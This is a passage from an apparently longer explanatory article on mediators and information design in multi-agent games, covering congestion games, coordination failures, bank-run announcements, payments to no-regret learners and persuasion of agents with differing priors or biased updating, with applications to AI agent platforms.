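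In the bad state, the agents all choose B on their own, which is already the best outcome. So the whole reduction from 1 to 7/8 came from the hidden state.

### A bar that is best half full

Congestion games have a convex potential because the cost of a choice never falls when more agents make it. In the earlier example of a platform that is useful only when moderately busy, more users can lower the cost. Koessler and colleagues take this example from Mitsche and colleagues, who call it the El Farol game after a bar in Santa Fe. If we write the game in costs instead of payoffs, staying home has a cost of 1. Going to the bar has a cost of 2 − 4y when the share y who go is at most a half, and 4y − 2 when it is larger.

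In these terms, the average cost is 1 in all three Wardrop equilibria, where nobody, a quarter or three quarters of the people go. The mediator cuts it to 2/3 by keeping everyone home a third of the time and sending a random half of them the rest of the time.

The people told to stay home are exactly indifferent between staying and going, so a slight suspicion that the bar is busy would send them there. The mediator can get some protection against this by leaving the bar empty 40% of the time. A person told to stay then expects going to cost about 1.14, and the average cost rises only from 0.67 to 0.70.

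The known state satisfies one condition of the theorem, but the potential isn't convex. It equals 1 + y − 2y² up to y = 1/2 and 2 − 3y + 2y² after that. It rises from 1 at y = 0 to 1.125 at y = 1/4, falls to 0.875 at y = 3/4 and then rises again. One of the three equilibria is at the maximum, y = 1/4, and the one where nobody goes, y = 0, is a local minimum with a higher potential than the global minimum at y = 3/4. The proof fails because it requires the tangent at y = 0 to stay below the curve, but that tangent slopes upwards and reaches 1.75 at y = 3/4, twice the height of the curve there.

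Mitsche and colleagues worked out the best mediator for bars with other cost curves. A mediator can beat the best Nash equilibrium only if going to an empty bar costs more than staying home, since otherwise a person told to stay home risks nothing by going. The mediator does much better when the empty bar costs much more. For example, if a bar costs nothing when 90% of people go and 1 when everyone goes, the best equilibrium again costs 1. If the empty bar costs 2.1, the mediator needs to leave it empty on only one night in twelve and can send 90% of people on the others, for an average cost of 0.175. If the empty bar costs 1.1, the risk of finding it empty deters people less, so the mediator has to keep everyone home about 45% of the time, and the average cost falls only to about 0.55. A planner who could give orders would get it to 0.1 in both cases.

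The possible gain has no upper limit in this family of games. Mitsche and colleagues were partly motivated by online services that work better with a reasonable number of users but slow down with too many, and platforms for AI agents could easily behave the same way.

### Populations with different costs

The game still has a convex potential when drivers have different starting points and destinations, provided that traffic on a road affects everyone on it equally. The theorem therefore still applies. It can fail if the same traffic affects two populations differently.

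Koessler and colleagues give an example of this, but it fails with the numbers they use. The first population can take *a* at a cost of 1, or *b* at a cost equal to twice the share of that population on *b*. Their mediator flips a coin to send the whole population to either *a* or *b*. But an agent sent to *b* disobeys, because its cost would be 2 there and only 1 on *a*. No other plan would work for this population either, because its costs depend only on its own choices, so it is playing an ordinary congestion game by itself.

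A different example does show the failure. Users and advertisers each choose between two platforms. Advertisers want to be where the users are, so an advertiser's cost is 1 minus the share of users on its platform. Users want to avoid advertisers, so a user's cost is twice the share of advertisers on the same platform, up to a maximum of 1. The cost reaches that maximum when half the advertisers are there.

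In the only Wardrop equilibrium, users and advertisers each split evenly between the platforms. If one platform had fewer advertisers, all the users would move there and the advertisers would follow. The cost is 1 for users and 1/2 for advertisers.

A mediator can flip one coin to choose a platform for all the users and a separate coin to choose one for all the advertisers. A user's recommendation doesn't reveal where the advertisers are, so the user's average loss is 1/2 on either platform and the user has no reason to disobey. The same is true of the advertisers. This lowers the users' average loss from 1 to 1/2 and leaves the advertisers' at 1/2.

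This game has no potential, convex or otherwise. A potential would require an extra advertiser to affect users' costs exactly as an extra user affects advertisers' costs, but here the two effects have opposite signs.

### When agents don't know the state

Koessler and colleagues use a simple game to show that the equivalence also fails when the state is hidden. Action a costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, b always costs 1/3, and there is no congestion. When a is free, the mediator sends everyone to a. When a costs 1, the mediator sends everyone to a with probability α and otherwise sends everyone to b. Agents told to take a believe it costs 1 with probability α/(1 + α), so they obey as long as α is at most 1/2.

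A policy with a fixed flow in each state cannot send everyone to a when a costs 1, because agents would then believe that a is expensive with probability at least 1/2. So this mediator produces flows that no average of such policies can produce, even though the potential is convex in both states.

The agents' average cost in this example is 1/6 + α/3. It is lowest when α = 0 and the mediator tells them the truth, and twice as high when α = 1/2, so the example doesn't show that concealment helps anyone. Concealment can help only when there is congestion as well as a hidden state, and the two-route game has both.

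The theorem's proof compares the mediator's plan with an agent who ignores the mediator and copies the flow that minimizes the potential. With a hidden state, the potential depends on the state, so the agent doesn't know which flow minimizes it and can only copy a flow that is the same in every state. The same argument then shows only that no plan agents will follow can have a higher average potential than if they had no information. In the two-route game, that ceiling is 31/32, and full disclosure gives the lowest possible value, 3/4. The mediator's best plan has a potential of 13/16, which is higher than under full disclosure, but its cost is lower.

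### Agents who learn from experience

Agents don't have to reason their way to an equilibrium for the theorem to apply. Suppose they play the same game many times and adjust as they go. An agent's regret is its average cost minus the average cost of the best single action in hindsight. Play has no regret if each agent's regret shrinks to zero, or below, over time. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee this.

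The no-regret condition is the same as the coarse condition, except that it averages over rounds instead of over the mediator's random choices. As a corollary, Koessler and colleagues show that if play has no regret in any game with complete information and a convex potential, costs converge to their Wardrop level and the average flow approaches the set of Wardrop equilibria. Avrim Blum, Eyal Even-Dar and Katrina Ligett had already proved that average costs converge in congestion games.

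In the good state of the two-route game, the regret from not always taking A is the average of (1 − y)² over the rounds. Once this regret falls to 0.01, at most 10% of agents are on B on average, and the average cost is above 0.9. So a mediator can't teach these agents to share the roads efficiently through any sequence of recommendations. To change the outcome, a designer would have to change the agents' costs, for instance by paying them.

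The corollary is about long-run averages. It gives no guarantee about early rounds, when costs may be well above or below the Wardrop level.

### What if some players are large?

The theorem is about infinite populations, but Koessler and colleagues also showed that it holds approximately in large finite ones. If the potential is convex, the correlated equilibria of the finite games approach mixtures of Wardrop equilibria as the largest agent's share of the flow shrinks to zero.

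With n equal agents in the good state of the two-route game, a mediator can keep at most one of them on B. That agent is willing to stay because joining the others would raise the cost of A to 1. If two agents were on B, either would gain by switching. With one agent on B, the average cost is 0.91 for ten agents and 0.99 for a hundred. The agents don't need a mediator even for this small reduction, since one agent on B is already a Nash equilibrium.

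A large player that can split its traffic, by contrast, can reduce the average travel time. Suppose one company controls a third of the vehicles and wants to minimise their total travel time. It sends half of them to B to keep A faster for the other half. The average travel time across all vehicles falls from 1 to about 0.86. The independent drivers benefit the most, with a travel time of 0.83, compared with an average of 0.92 for the company's vehicles.

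A mediator may still have nothing to add when players can vary their actions continuously, as a company can when it divides a fleet. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, proved that if there are finitely many such players and the game has a smooth concave potential (the counterpart for payoffs of a convex potential for costs), every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of action combinations that maximise the potential. If the potential is strictly concave and the sets of available actions are compact, there is only one correlated equilibrium.

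Two companies with half the vehicles each fit these assumptions. Each sends two thirds of its fleet to A, and the average cost is 7/9, or about 0.78. The best possible is 0.75, but no mediator can get them closer to it with recommendations alone. A mediator that makes players commit to following its recommendations before seeing them can sometimes do better in games of this type. Koessler and colleagues cite an example by Hervé Moulin, Indrajit Ray and Sonali Sen Gupta in which a coarse correlated equilibrium is more efficient than the only correlated equilibrium. With infinitely many small players, that advantage disappears.

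Mediators are more useful when players are large and can't split. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) studies games in which each player picks one facility and its payoff depends on how many others picked the same one. It measures the ratio of the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium to the best in a Nash equilibrium. With two players and payoffs that never rise with crowding, the ratio is always 1. With three players and two facilities, it can be arbitrarily large. If payoffs fall linearly with the number of users, the ratio for two facilities is at most about 1.62 for any number of players, though the largest ratio the paper found in an example was 9/8.

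These ratios aren't directly comparable with ratios of costs, because adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratios. For costs that rise linearly with use, Mitsche and colleagues derive a much lower limit from work by George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias. Even with large players, the best Nash equilibrium costs at most 1.5% more than the best mediated outcome.

Koessler and colleagues explain that the many-player examples by Ashlagi and colleagues don't contradict the theorem, because some players in them stay large as others join, and the cost functions change with the number of players. The second reason matters for computer systems with hard limits. If a server can handle 999 agents and crashes when the thousandth connects, any one of a thousand agents may be the one that crashes it, so no agent is negligible even though each is only 0.1% of the population.

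The structure of a network can also make small agents important. In the virus inoculation game, each computer on a grid either pays 1 for protection or risks a loss of L from an infection that spreads through unprotected neighbours. Mitsche and colleagues report that, with n computers, a mediator can improve on the best Nash equilibrium by a factor that grows like the cube root of n/L. More computers make the mediator more useful because one protected machine can shield everything behind it. In some games, the presence of malicious players makes the others better off, because fear makes them more careful. *Fear in Mediation*, by Díaz, Mitsche and colleagues, presents a mediator that achieves this benefit in the inoculation game without any malicious players, and proves that no mediator can do so in the congestion games known to have this property.

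### Do copies of one model count as one player?

A million AI agents running on the same model, or a million people asking the same AI system for directions, can count as a million small players or as one large one, depending on what each agent is trying to achieve and who makes the decision. If each agent minimises only its own user's travel time and takes the traffic as given, the agents are small players and the theorem applies, however similar their reasoning is.

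*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models the opposite case, in which AI advisers care about the total payoff of all their clients and the clients follow their advice. The clients play many separate small games against randomly assigned opponents. If each adviser has clients in only one role, such as buyer or seller, the outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. New equilibria can appear only when an adviser may be guiding more than one player in the same game.

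One example is a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −5. One adviser has 90% of the clients in each role and the other has 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large adviser tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large adviser's clients average −2.3 and the small one's average −0.4. Without advisers, everyone would defect and get −4. In a game that rewards players for choosing the same action as the majority, however, the larger adviser's clients do better.

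In a single crowd game like the two-route game, an adviser of this kind would act like the company with a fleet, sending some of its clients to B to keep A fast for the rest. This works only if the clients obey, because a client on B who knows the state can see that A is faster and will switch if it is free to. An adviser whose clients can ignore it is just another mediator, so the theorem applies to it.

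Shaki and colleagues suggest that today's language models are mostly optimised to give each user a useful answer, which would make their users small players. They expect providers may increasingly care about results across all their clients.

Copies might also behave like one large player, even without an adviser, if each assumed that the others would decide as it does. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a good reason to act differently. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what it indicates about the choices of others. If all the agents in the good state were identical copies that followed evidential decision theory, each would choose A with probability 1/2, because that is the best rule for all of them to follow at once. Their average cost would be 3/4, which no mediator could achieve with agents who take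 the traffic as given.

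## Will the agents settle on the equilibrium the mediator wants?

Obedience only requires that following the mediator be best for each agent if the others follow too. The same messages can therefore support another equilibrium, in which agents ignore the mediator and the outcome is much worse. Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) is optimistic because it treats an outcome as achievable if at least one equilibrium produces it. Economists call this partial implementation. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to produce the intended outcome, so it doesn't matter which one the agents settle on.

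The platform that is useful only when moderately busy has this problem. The mediator's invitations can raise the average payoff there, but they have no effect if users ignore them and nobody joins. That outcome is also an equilibrium, because anyone who joined alone would get 0 instead of 1.

When agents know the state, no choice of messages can remove such equilibria. If the other agents ignore their messages, an agent learns nothing useful from its own, so every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium. A designer who expects the worst can therefore count on no more than the payoff from the worst Nash equilibrium. Whitmeyer notes that obedient recommendations can always secure that payoff.

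### When there is only one equilibrium

When the state is hidden, messages also give agents information about it, and agents may have reason to act on that information whatever the others do. In the two-route game, this leaves only one equilibrium. An agent who hears "A" knows that the state is good, and in the good state A is faster than B unless every agent takes it. Not every agent will, because those who hear "B" would do worse by joining. So agents who hear "A" take A. Agents who hear "B" can work this out and expect a travel time of at least 7/6 on A, so they take B.

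Koessler and colleagues proved that the same is true of a class of games. If the potential is strictly concave in every state, every information policy with finitely many groups and messages has exactly one equilibrium outcome. (If the potential is written in costs, it must instead be strictly convex, like a bowl with no flat stretches.) Simple recommendations then fully implement any Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium (BCWE) that uses finitely many flows with rational shares, and come as close as the designer likes to any other BCWE. In most other games, full implementation needs complicated messages, often with infinitely many possible values.

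The proof turns the game with messages into a larger game without a hidden state. Each combination of a group and a message it might hear becomes a separate population. The larger game's potential is the average of the original potentials over all states and messages. Because the original potentials are bowl-shaped, their average is too, and the equilibria are the flows at the bottom. If the original potentials have no flat stretches, only one set of total flows is at the bottom. In the two-route game, the lowest potential that agents can reach with the mediator's messages is 13/16, and they reach it only by obeying.

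The same curvature makes a mediator useless when agents know the state and reliable when they don't. In both cases, the agents settle at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Messages can't change this function if the agents already know the state. If they don't, the messages determine which situations they can tell apart, which moves the lowest point. This is why no information, full information and the mediator's private messages lead to different flows in the two-route game. Each policy has only one equilibrium, so the designer can predict the flows it will produce.

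Agents don't have to optimise perfectly either. Koessler and colleagues show that if agents settle for nearly the best action, the outcome stays near the intended one. In the two-route game, agents who ignore savings of less than 1/6 still do exactly what the mediator recommends.

If the potential is concave but has flat stretches, only the expected total payoff is certain. Suppose every trip has two legs, and each leg has a north road and a south road. Half the drivers could stay north and half stay south, or everyone could switch sides after the first leg. Each road carries the same traffic either way, so the messages may not determine which pattern occurs. This doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about average travel time, but one who wants drivers to stay on one side can't be sure they will.

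Full implementation is just as reliable when the designer has bad aims. The market-entry plan that raised firms' profits at their customers' expense also has only one equilibrium outcome.

### Games where agents want to match each other

The theorem doesn't cover games of strategic complements, where an action becomes more attractive as more agents take it. For example, depositors want to leave their money in a bank if others do, and a company gains more from a communication protocol if its partners also use it. In these games the potential curves the other way, and both "everyone acts" and "no one acts" can be equilibria.

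*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) assumes that agents will play the smallest equilibrium, the one where the fewest of them act. One can find it by starting with no agents acting, then repeatedly adding those that would gain by acting, until no others would.

Their small example is about vaccination, but it applies at least as well to adopting a shared protocol. Three agents each decide whether to adopt the protocol, and the state is strong or weak with equal probability. In the strong state, an agent gains 0.4 by adopting alone and 0.25 more for each other adopter. In the weak state, it loses 1 by adopting alone, and each other adopter reduces the loss by 0.05. The designer values full adoption at 12 in the strong state and 6 in the weak one.

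A designer who checks only obedience would tell everyone to adopt in both states, expecting a value of 9. If all three adopt, each gains 0.9 in the strong state and loses 0.9 in the weak one, so they are only just willing to obey. But an agent who expects the others to stay out would lose 0.3 on average by adopting. So there is also an equilibrium in which nobody adopts, and its value is 0.

The designer can rule out that equilibrium by recommending adoption less often in the weak state, which makes a recommendation stronger evidence against that state. With a public announcement, each agent must be willing to adopt even if no other agent does, so the designer has to recommend adoption less than 40% of the time in the weak state. The value is then about 7.2.

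The designer can achieve more with private invitations. Farhadi and Chli use a condition from Stephen Morris, Daisuke Oyama and Satoru Takahashi called sequential obedience. The designer puts the agents in a random order, and each must be willing to adopt even if only those before it do. An agent that doesn't know its place thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two others adopt before it. Its average gain from adopting is 0.65 in the strong state and its average loss is 0.95 in the weak one. In the weak state, the designer can therefore invite everyone up to 68% of the time (0.65/0.95), which gives a value of 8.05.

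Farhadi and Chli point out that adoption collapses if the designer announces the same plan publicly. Adoption can also collapse if the designer only sends plain private invitations, because an agent who gets one knows that the others got one too, and would lose about 0.17 on average by adopting alone. The designer also has to give agents some information about the order.

Numbered invitations can make adoption the only equilibrium for the agents who receive them. The designer picks a random starting number from 1 to 100 and gives the three agents consecutive numbers in random order. In the weak state, the starting number is always 3 or higher, so an agent with number 1 or 2 knows that the state is strong and adopts regardless of what the others do. An agent with number 3 knows that anyone with a lower number will adopt, which is enough to make adopting worthwhile. The same reasoning then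 applies to each higher number in turn. This works if the designer sends invitations 67% of the time in the weak state.

| Plan | How often it recommends adoption in the weak state | Value if agents coordinate well | Value in the smallest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice in both states | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Public announcement | 68% | 8.05 | 0 |
| Public announcement | just under 40% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
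| Numbered private invitations | 67% | 8.01 | 8.01 |

A designer who plans for the worst case gives up about 11% of the best-case value. The optimistic plan is better only if the chance that the agents coordinate well is above 89%.

With more states, Farhadi and Chli's best policy is a threshold on each state's score, which is the potential when everyone acts divided by the designer's value for that outcome. Starting from the highest score, the designer recommends action to everyone in one state after another until sequential obedience only just holds, using a lottery in the last state if necessary. In the remaining states, it recommends action to nobody. The amount of computation depends on the number of states, not the number of agents. The rule assumes that partial participation is worth no more than a proportional share of full participation, and that in at least one state an agent gains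 by acting even if no one else does.

In another calculated example, ten agents chose whether to adopt a technology, with 100 possible levels of readiness from 0.01 to 1. The optimistic plan recommended adoption when readiness was above 0.28, but in the equilibrium with the least adoption, nobody adopted. The cautious plan had everyone adopt above 0.56. Everyone adopted under either plan when adoption costs were low and nobody did when they were high, so the plans differed only when costs were in a middle range. The agents were cautious by assumption, so these results don't show how often real agents would fail to coordinate.

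### Public announcements that prevent a run

The agents in that example all start with the same information, so the designer has to create differences in what they know. Investors in a bank already know different things, and a regulator usually has to tell them all the same thing. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies what a regulator should announce if it expects investors to behave in the worst way that is still rational.

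In the model, a bank of strength θ survives if the share of investors who put money in is greater than 1 − θ. A bank with strength 0 or less always fails, and one with strength above 1 always survives. Between those levels, survival depends on how many investors put money in.

They prove that the best announcement always leads all investors to take the same action, but leaves them with different beliefs about the bank. Some invest because their own information suggests the bank is safe enough even if nobody else invests. Others invest because they can count on the first group to do so. If the regulator revealed the exact strength of a vulnerable bank, no investor would have a reason to invest without expecting others to.

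Sometimes a pass or fail grade isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2, and investors invest only if they think the bank has at least, say, a 52% chance of surviving. Each investor has a private tip, high or low, and the chance of each tip depends on the bank's strength. Suppose the regulator passes every bank that could survive, which means every bank with strength above 0. Investors with either tip then think there is a 50% chance that the bank is strong enough to survive without them. If they expect a run, that is less than the 52% they need, so they stay out and the weaker half of the passing banks fail.

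The regulator can save all these banks by also announcing whether the bank's strength is close to 1 (from 5/6 to 7/6) or further away. If it is further away, investors with a high tip see an 8/15 (53%) chance that the bank is safe without help, so they invest. Their money is enough to save any bank stronger than 1/3. Investors with a low tip see an 11/15 chance that the bank is that strong, so they invest too. If the bank's strength is close to 1, investors with a low tip see a two-thirds chance that the bank is safe without help, so they invest, which leads those with a high tip to invest too.

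The extra detail helps because it changes which investors are more optimistic. Inostroza and Pavan prove that announcing only pass or fail is enough when no announcement can change that ordering. Even then, a regulator that only wants to minimise failures may do better than a simple cutoff by passing some weaker banks and failing some stronger ones, because this makes it harder for investors to become jointly certain that a bank is vulnerable. A cutoff is best if, among other conditions, the regulator's benefit from saving a bank rises quickly enough with the bank's strength.

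A designer who can make announcements over time can also stay silent while players take its preferred action, and release some public information if they start to switch away from it. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) shows that in coordination games with two actions, this policy makes the largest equilibrium the designer could achieve the only one. The designer also has no reason to abandon the policy partway through, so it doesn't need to commit in advance.

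### Paying agents while they learn

If information can't rule out the bad equilibria, a mediator with money may be able to, sometimes just by promising a payment. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give the example of two owners choosing a message format for their negotiating agents.

| | Second owner picks free text | Second owner picks structured |
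|---|---|---|
| First owner picks free text | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| First owner picks structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. Suppose the mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any owner who picks free text when the other doesn't. Free text is then better for each owner whatever the other does, so both pick it and the mediator never pays the bonus. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz had shown earlier that such promises work for any pure Nash equilibrium, one where nobody randomises.

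Agents that learn by trial and error will sometimes pick the wrong action, so the mediator will have to pay some of these bonuses. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) worked out the cost when the mediator knows nothing about the agents' behaviour except a limit on their regret.

No fixed total budget is enough to steer agents to the intended equilibrium in every game, because agents with no regret can stay in a bad equilibrium indefinitely and may return to it when the money runs out. But the average payment per round can shrink to zero. In a game where everyone acts once per round, the mediator pays each agent a small bonus α for the intended action and compensates agents who take it when others don't. An agent then loses at least α whenever it does something else, so if its average regret is ε, it can do that in at most a fraction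 ε/α of rounds. The average payment per agent is roughly α + ε/α, ignoring constants. This is smallest when α = √ε, which makes the payment proportional to √ε, so it shrinks to zero as regret does.

Standard learning algorithms have average regret that shrinks like T^(−1/2) over T rounds, so the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/4). Halving the average payment therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment still grows, roughly like T^(3/4).

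The cost also depends on what the mediator can observe. If each round has several steps, the T^(−1/4) rate requires the mediator to see every agent's full strategy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never came up. A mediator that sees only what actually happened, such as an operator that sees only the agents' transactions, can still steer the agents, but the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The mediator must also be able to offer larger and larger single-round payments, because no fixed cap works for every game.

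Zhang and colleagues describe a game in which payments that shrink to zero on average can't lead agents to an equilibrium where they randomise. If the mediator can also give advice, it can steer them to any BCE by rewarding them for following it. This fills the gap in partial implementation, though the mediator has to make payments. In tests on benchmark games with standard learning algorithms, small payments were usually enough to bring the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. The guarantee covers only agents whose regret shrinks, so it may not apply to a language model that doesn't learn from its past rounds.

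### Intervening when owners choose their agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should also act earlier, when owners choose an agent's model and tools. Those choices are themselves a game, because how well an agent does depends on which other agents it meets.

In one example, two owners prepare agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second owner can add a pricing tool that improves its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second owner adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first owner gets all of the gain, and the second owner's payoff drops slightly to 3.85.

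A platform can also influence these choices through information alone. Suppose it knows how adventurous users want agents to be, and each owner wants to match that preference but doesn't know it. The platform wants agents to match the preference on average but also to vary. It can send each owner a different noisy recommendation, with noise that cancels out exactly in the average. There is no bad equilibrium, because each owner's payoff depends only on its own setting and the users' preference.

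Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on bargaining between 13 language models, now several generations old. They treated each model's average results as payoffs in a game where two owners each choose a model. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both owners to Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash raised the total payoff by about 11%. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was also allowed, there was another equilibrium with a lower total payoff than without a mediator.

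Recommendations backed by vouchers, which an owner receives only if both owners follow the advice, raised the total by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total, leaving a net gain of about 20%. These figures were calculated by solving for equilibria and were not tested on real owners. The calculation also checks only that each owner would follow the advice if the other did, so it is another case of partial implementation.

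Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that such restrictions could discourage useful tools and hurt model providers who have no say in them. A platform that sells its own models would also have a commercial reason to exclude rivals, even if that didn't help the owners.

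## What happens when agents' beliefs or goals differ from the designer's model?

Whether agents obey depends on what they believe and want, and the mediator may be wrong about both. In the two-route game, an agent told to take B expects A to cost 1/2 in the good state and 3/2 in the bad one. B costs 1, halfway between, so the agent obeys only if it thinks the bad state is at least as likely as the good one.

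Suppose the mediator correctly believes that the bad state occurs half the time, but all the agents give it a probability of q. In the bad state every agent hears "B", and in the good state only half of them do, so hearing "B" doubles an agent's odds of the bad state from q/(1 − q) to 2q/(1 − q). The new odds are at least even if q is 1/3 or more. Agents who hear "A" know that the state is good, whatever q is. The agents therefore still follow the mediator's recommendations if they are somewhat too optimistic, or too pessimistic by any amount short of certainty.

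If q is below 1/3, some of the agents who hear "B" take A anyway, until A is so crowded that the others have no reason to join them. The share who switch is (1 − 3q)/(1 + 3q).

| Agents' probability of the bad state | Share of those told "B" who take A | Average cost | Average cost if the mediator knows q and adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
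| 0.1 | 7/13 | 1.19 | 0.91 |

Most of the harm occurs in the bad state, when the agents who switched encounter the accident. Once q is below about 0.18, the plan is worse than full disclosure, which has an average cost of 1 whatever the agents' prior, because agents who know the state don't need a prior. Telling the agents nothing would be even worse. With q at 0.1, 85% of them would take A in both states, and the average cost would be 1.51.

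A mediator that knows q can adjust by sending more agents to A in the good state, which makes a recommendation of "B" stronger evidence of an accident. If it sends a share y to A, the agents told "B" obey as long as (1 − y)² is at most q/(2(1 − q)). With q at 0.1, it has to send 76% of the agents to A, and the average cost is 0.91. So nearly all of the increase from 0.875 to 1.19 comes from the mediator not knowing what the agents believe.

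The margin for error also depends on the wording of the messages. If the designer instead informed only a random half of the agents, the uninformed half would stay on B only if q were at least 1/2, so any excess optimism would cause agents to leave B.

Now suppose the agents have the right prior, but their cost for B is b, while the designer assumes it is 1. An agent told "A" obeys if b is at least 1/2, and an agent told "B" obeys if b is at most 7/6. Between those limits, agents follow both recommendations, so the designer's mistake doesn't change the traffic.

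Outside them, the direction of the mediator's error matters a great deal. If b is 0.4, agents leave A until only 40% of them are on it in the good state, and the average cost, as the designer measures it, rises only to 0.88. If b is 1.5, 40% of the agents who hear "B" take A, and the average cost rises to about 1.08, compared with 1 under full disclosure.

### Agents who start from a different prior

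The general theory of persuasion under open disagreement comes from Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*. They assume that the designer (the sender, in their terms) and the agent know each other's priors, that neither rules out a state the other thinks possible, and that they agree on how likely each message is in each state. The agent's belief after any message then follows from the designer's:

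agent's belief in θ = designer's belief in θ × r(θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all states),

where r(θ) is the agent's prior for θ divided by the designer's. For example, in the two-route game the mediator gives the bad state a probability of 2/3 after "B". With q at 0.2, r is 0.4 for the bad state and 1.6 for the good one, so the agent's probability is 1/3.

The designer can therefore still solve a linear program, with the agents' prior in the obedience inequalities and its own prior in the objective. Disagreement changes which ways of persuading are worth using, but it adds no new ones. Alonso and Câmara proved that if there are at least three states and the agent's action depends smoothly on its expectation of the state, the designer can gain from some information policy for almost every pair of priors. This is true even if the designer and the agent have opposite goals.

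In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without any test, his effort is 1.7. The politician expects a test that fully reveals the benefit to lower his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can run a test that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it isn't, so she expects an average effort of 1.8.

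The politician's gain depends on her being right. The bureaucrat thinks the encouraging result is only 60% likely, and if his prior is accurate, his average effort is 1.7 with or without the test. Similarly, how well a safety plan works when it exploits a disagreement between designer and agent depends on how accurate the designer's prior is.

The test also has to be one whose higher results don't always point to higher states. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik and colleagues (2020) showed that when the agent is already more optimistic than the designer, as here, ordinary tests whose higher results always point to higher states can only hurt the designer. Among those ordinary tests, the politician would do best with one that reveals nothing.

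### Agents who misread evidence or choose at random

Agents may also draw the wrong conclusions from what they hear. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) studied agents whose belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one. This covers many errors, such as overreaction to evidence, neglect of the prior, and conservatism, where the agent ends up partway between its prior and the correct belief. If the designer knows the distortion, it can still calculate the best policy, which never needs more messages than there are states.

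In the two-route game, conservative agents still obey if their prior is right. The prior probability of the bad state is 1/2, the correct probability after "B" is 2/3, and any belief in between is enough for obedience. But a slightly wrong prior and conservative updating can together cause disobedience, even if each would be harmless alone. For example, agents with a prior of 0.4 disobey if they move less than about 58% of the way from that prior to the belief Bayes' rule would give them.

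Other policies have no such margin. In the earlier investment example, a recommendation to invest raises the firm's belief exactly to its break-even point of 65%. If the firm closes only 90% of the gap between its prior and that belief, it never invests, and the government's success rate falls from 77.5% to zero. A government that allows for this can recommend investment in 51% of bad cases instead of 55%. The firm then invests 75.6% of the time, about two percentage points less than under the original policy.

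Some errors also undermine the principle that recommendations are enough. Suppose a server is in one of three equally likely conditions: failing, healthy and fast, or healthy and slow. When the server is failing, the mediator sends message 1 or message 2 with equal probability. When the server is fast, the mediator sends message 1 half the time, and when it is slow, the mediator sends message 2 half the time. An agent overreacts by squaring the probability of the message in each condition before applying Bayes's rule. After either message, it thinks the server is failing with probability 1/2. If the agent uses the server whenever that probability is at most 60%, it will use the server after either message.

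Now the mediator replaces both messages with "use it". This message arrives with probability 1 if the server is failing and 1/2 in each of the other conditions. The agent squares these probabilities to get 1, 1/4 and 1/4, so it thinks the server is failing with probability 2/3 and refuses to use it. An agent who followed Bayes's rule would still say 1/2. De Clippel and Zhang proved that with three or more states, simple recommendations are always enough for a one-to-one distortion only if it turns any mixture of two correct beliefs into a mixture of the two corresponding distorted beliefs. Conservative updating and starting from a different prior meet this condition, but over- and underreaction to evidence do not.

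They also compared kinds of agents across all possible goals for the designer and the agents. They found that no one-to-one distortion is always easier or always harder to work with than correct updating, so a designer can't assume that careless agents will be easier to steer.

These analyses let the designer release information only once, as *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) argues that releasing information in steps can work better on conservative agents. Suppose such an agent moves only halfway from its current belief towards the correct one each time it receives evidence. Conclusive evidence takes it from 50% to 75%, and the same evidence again takes it to 87.5%.

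Other agents understand the evidence but don't always pick the best action. In the standard model, quantal response, the odds that an agent picks one action over another depend on how much better it is. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, studied how this affects persuasion when a single agent chooses whether to act and the designer always wants it to.

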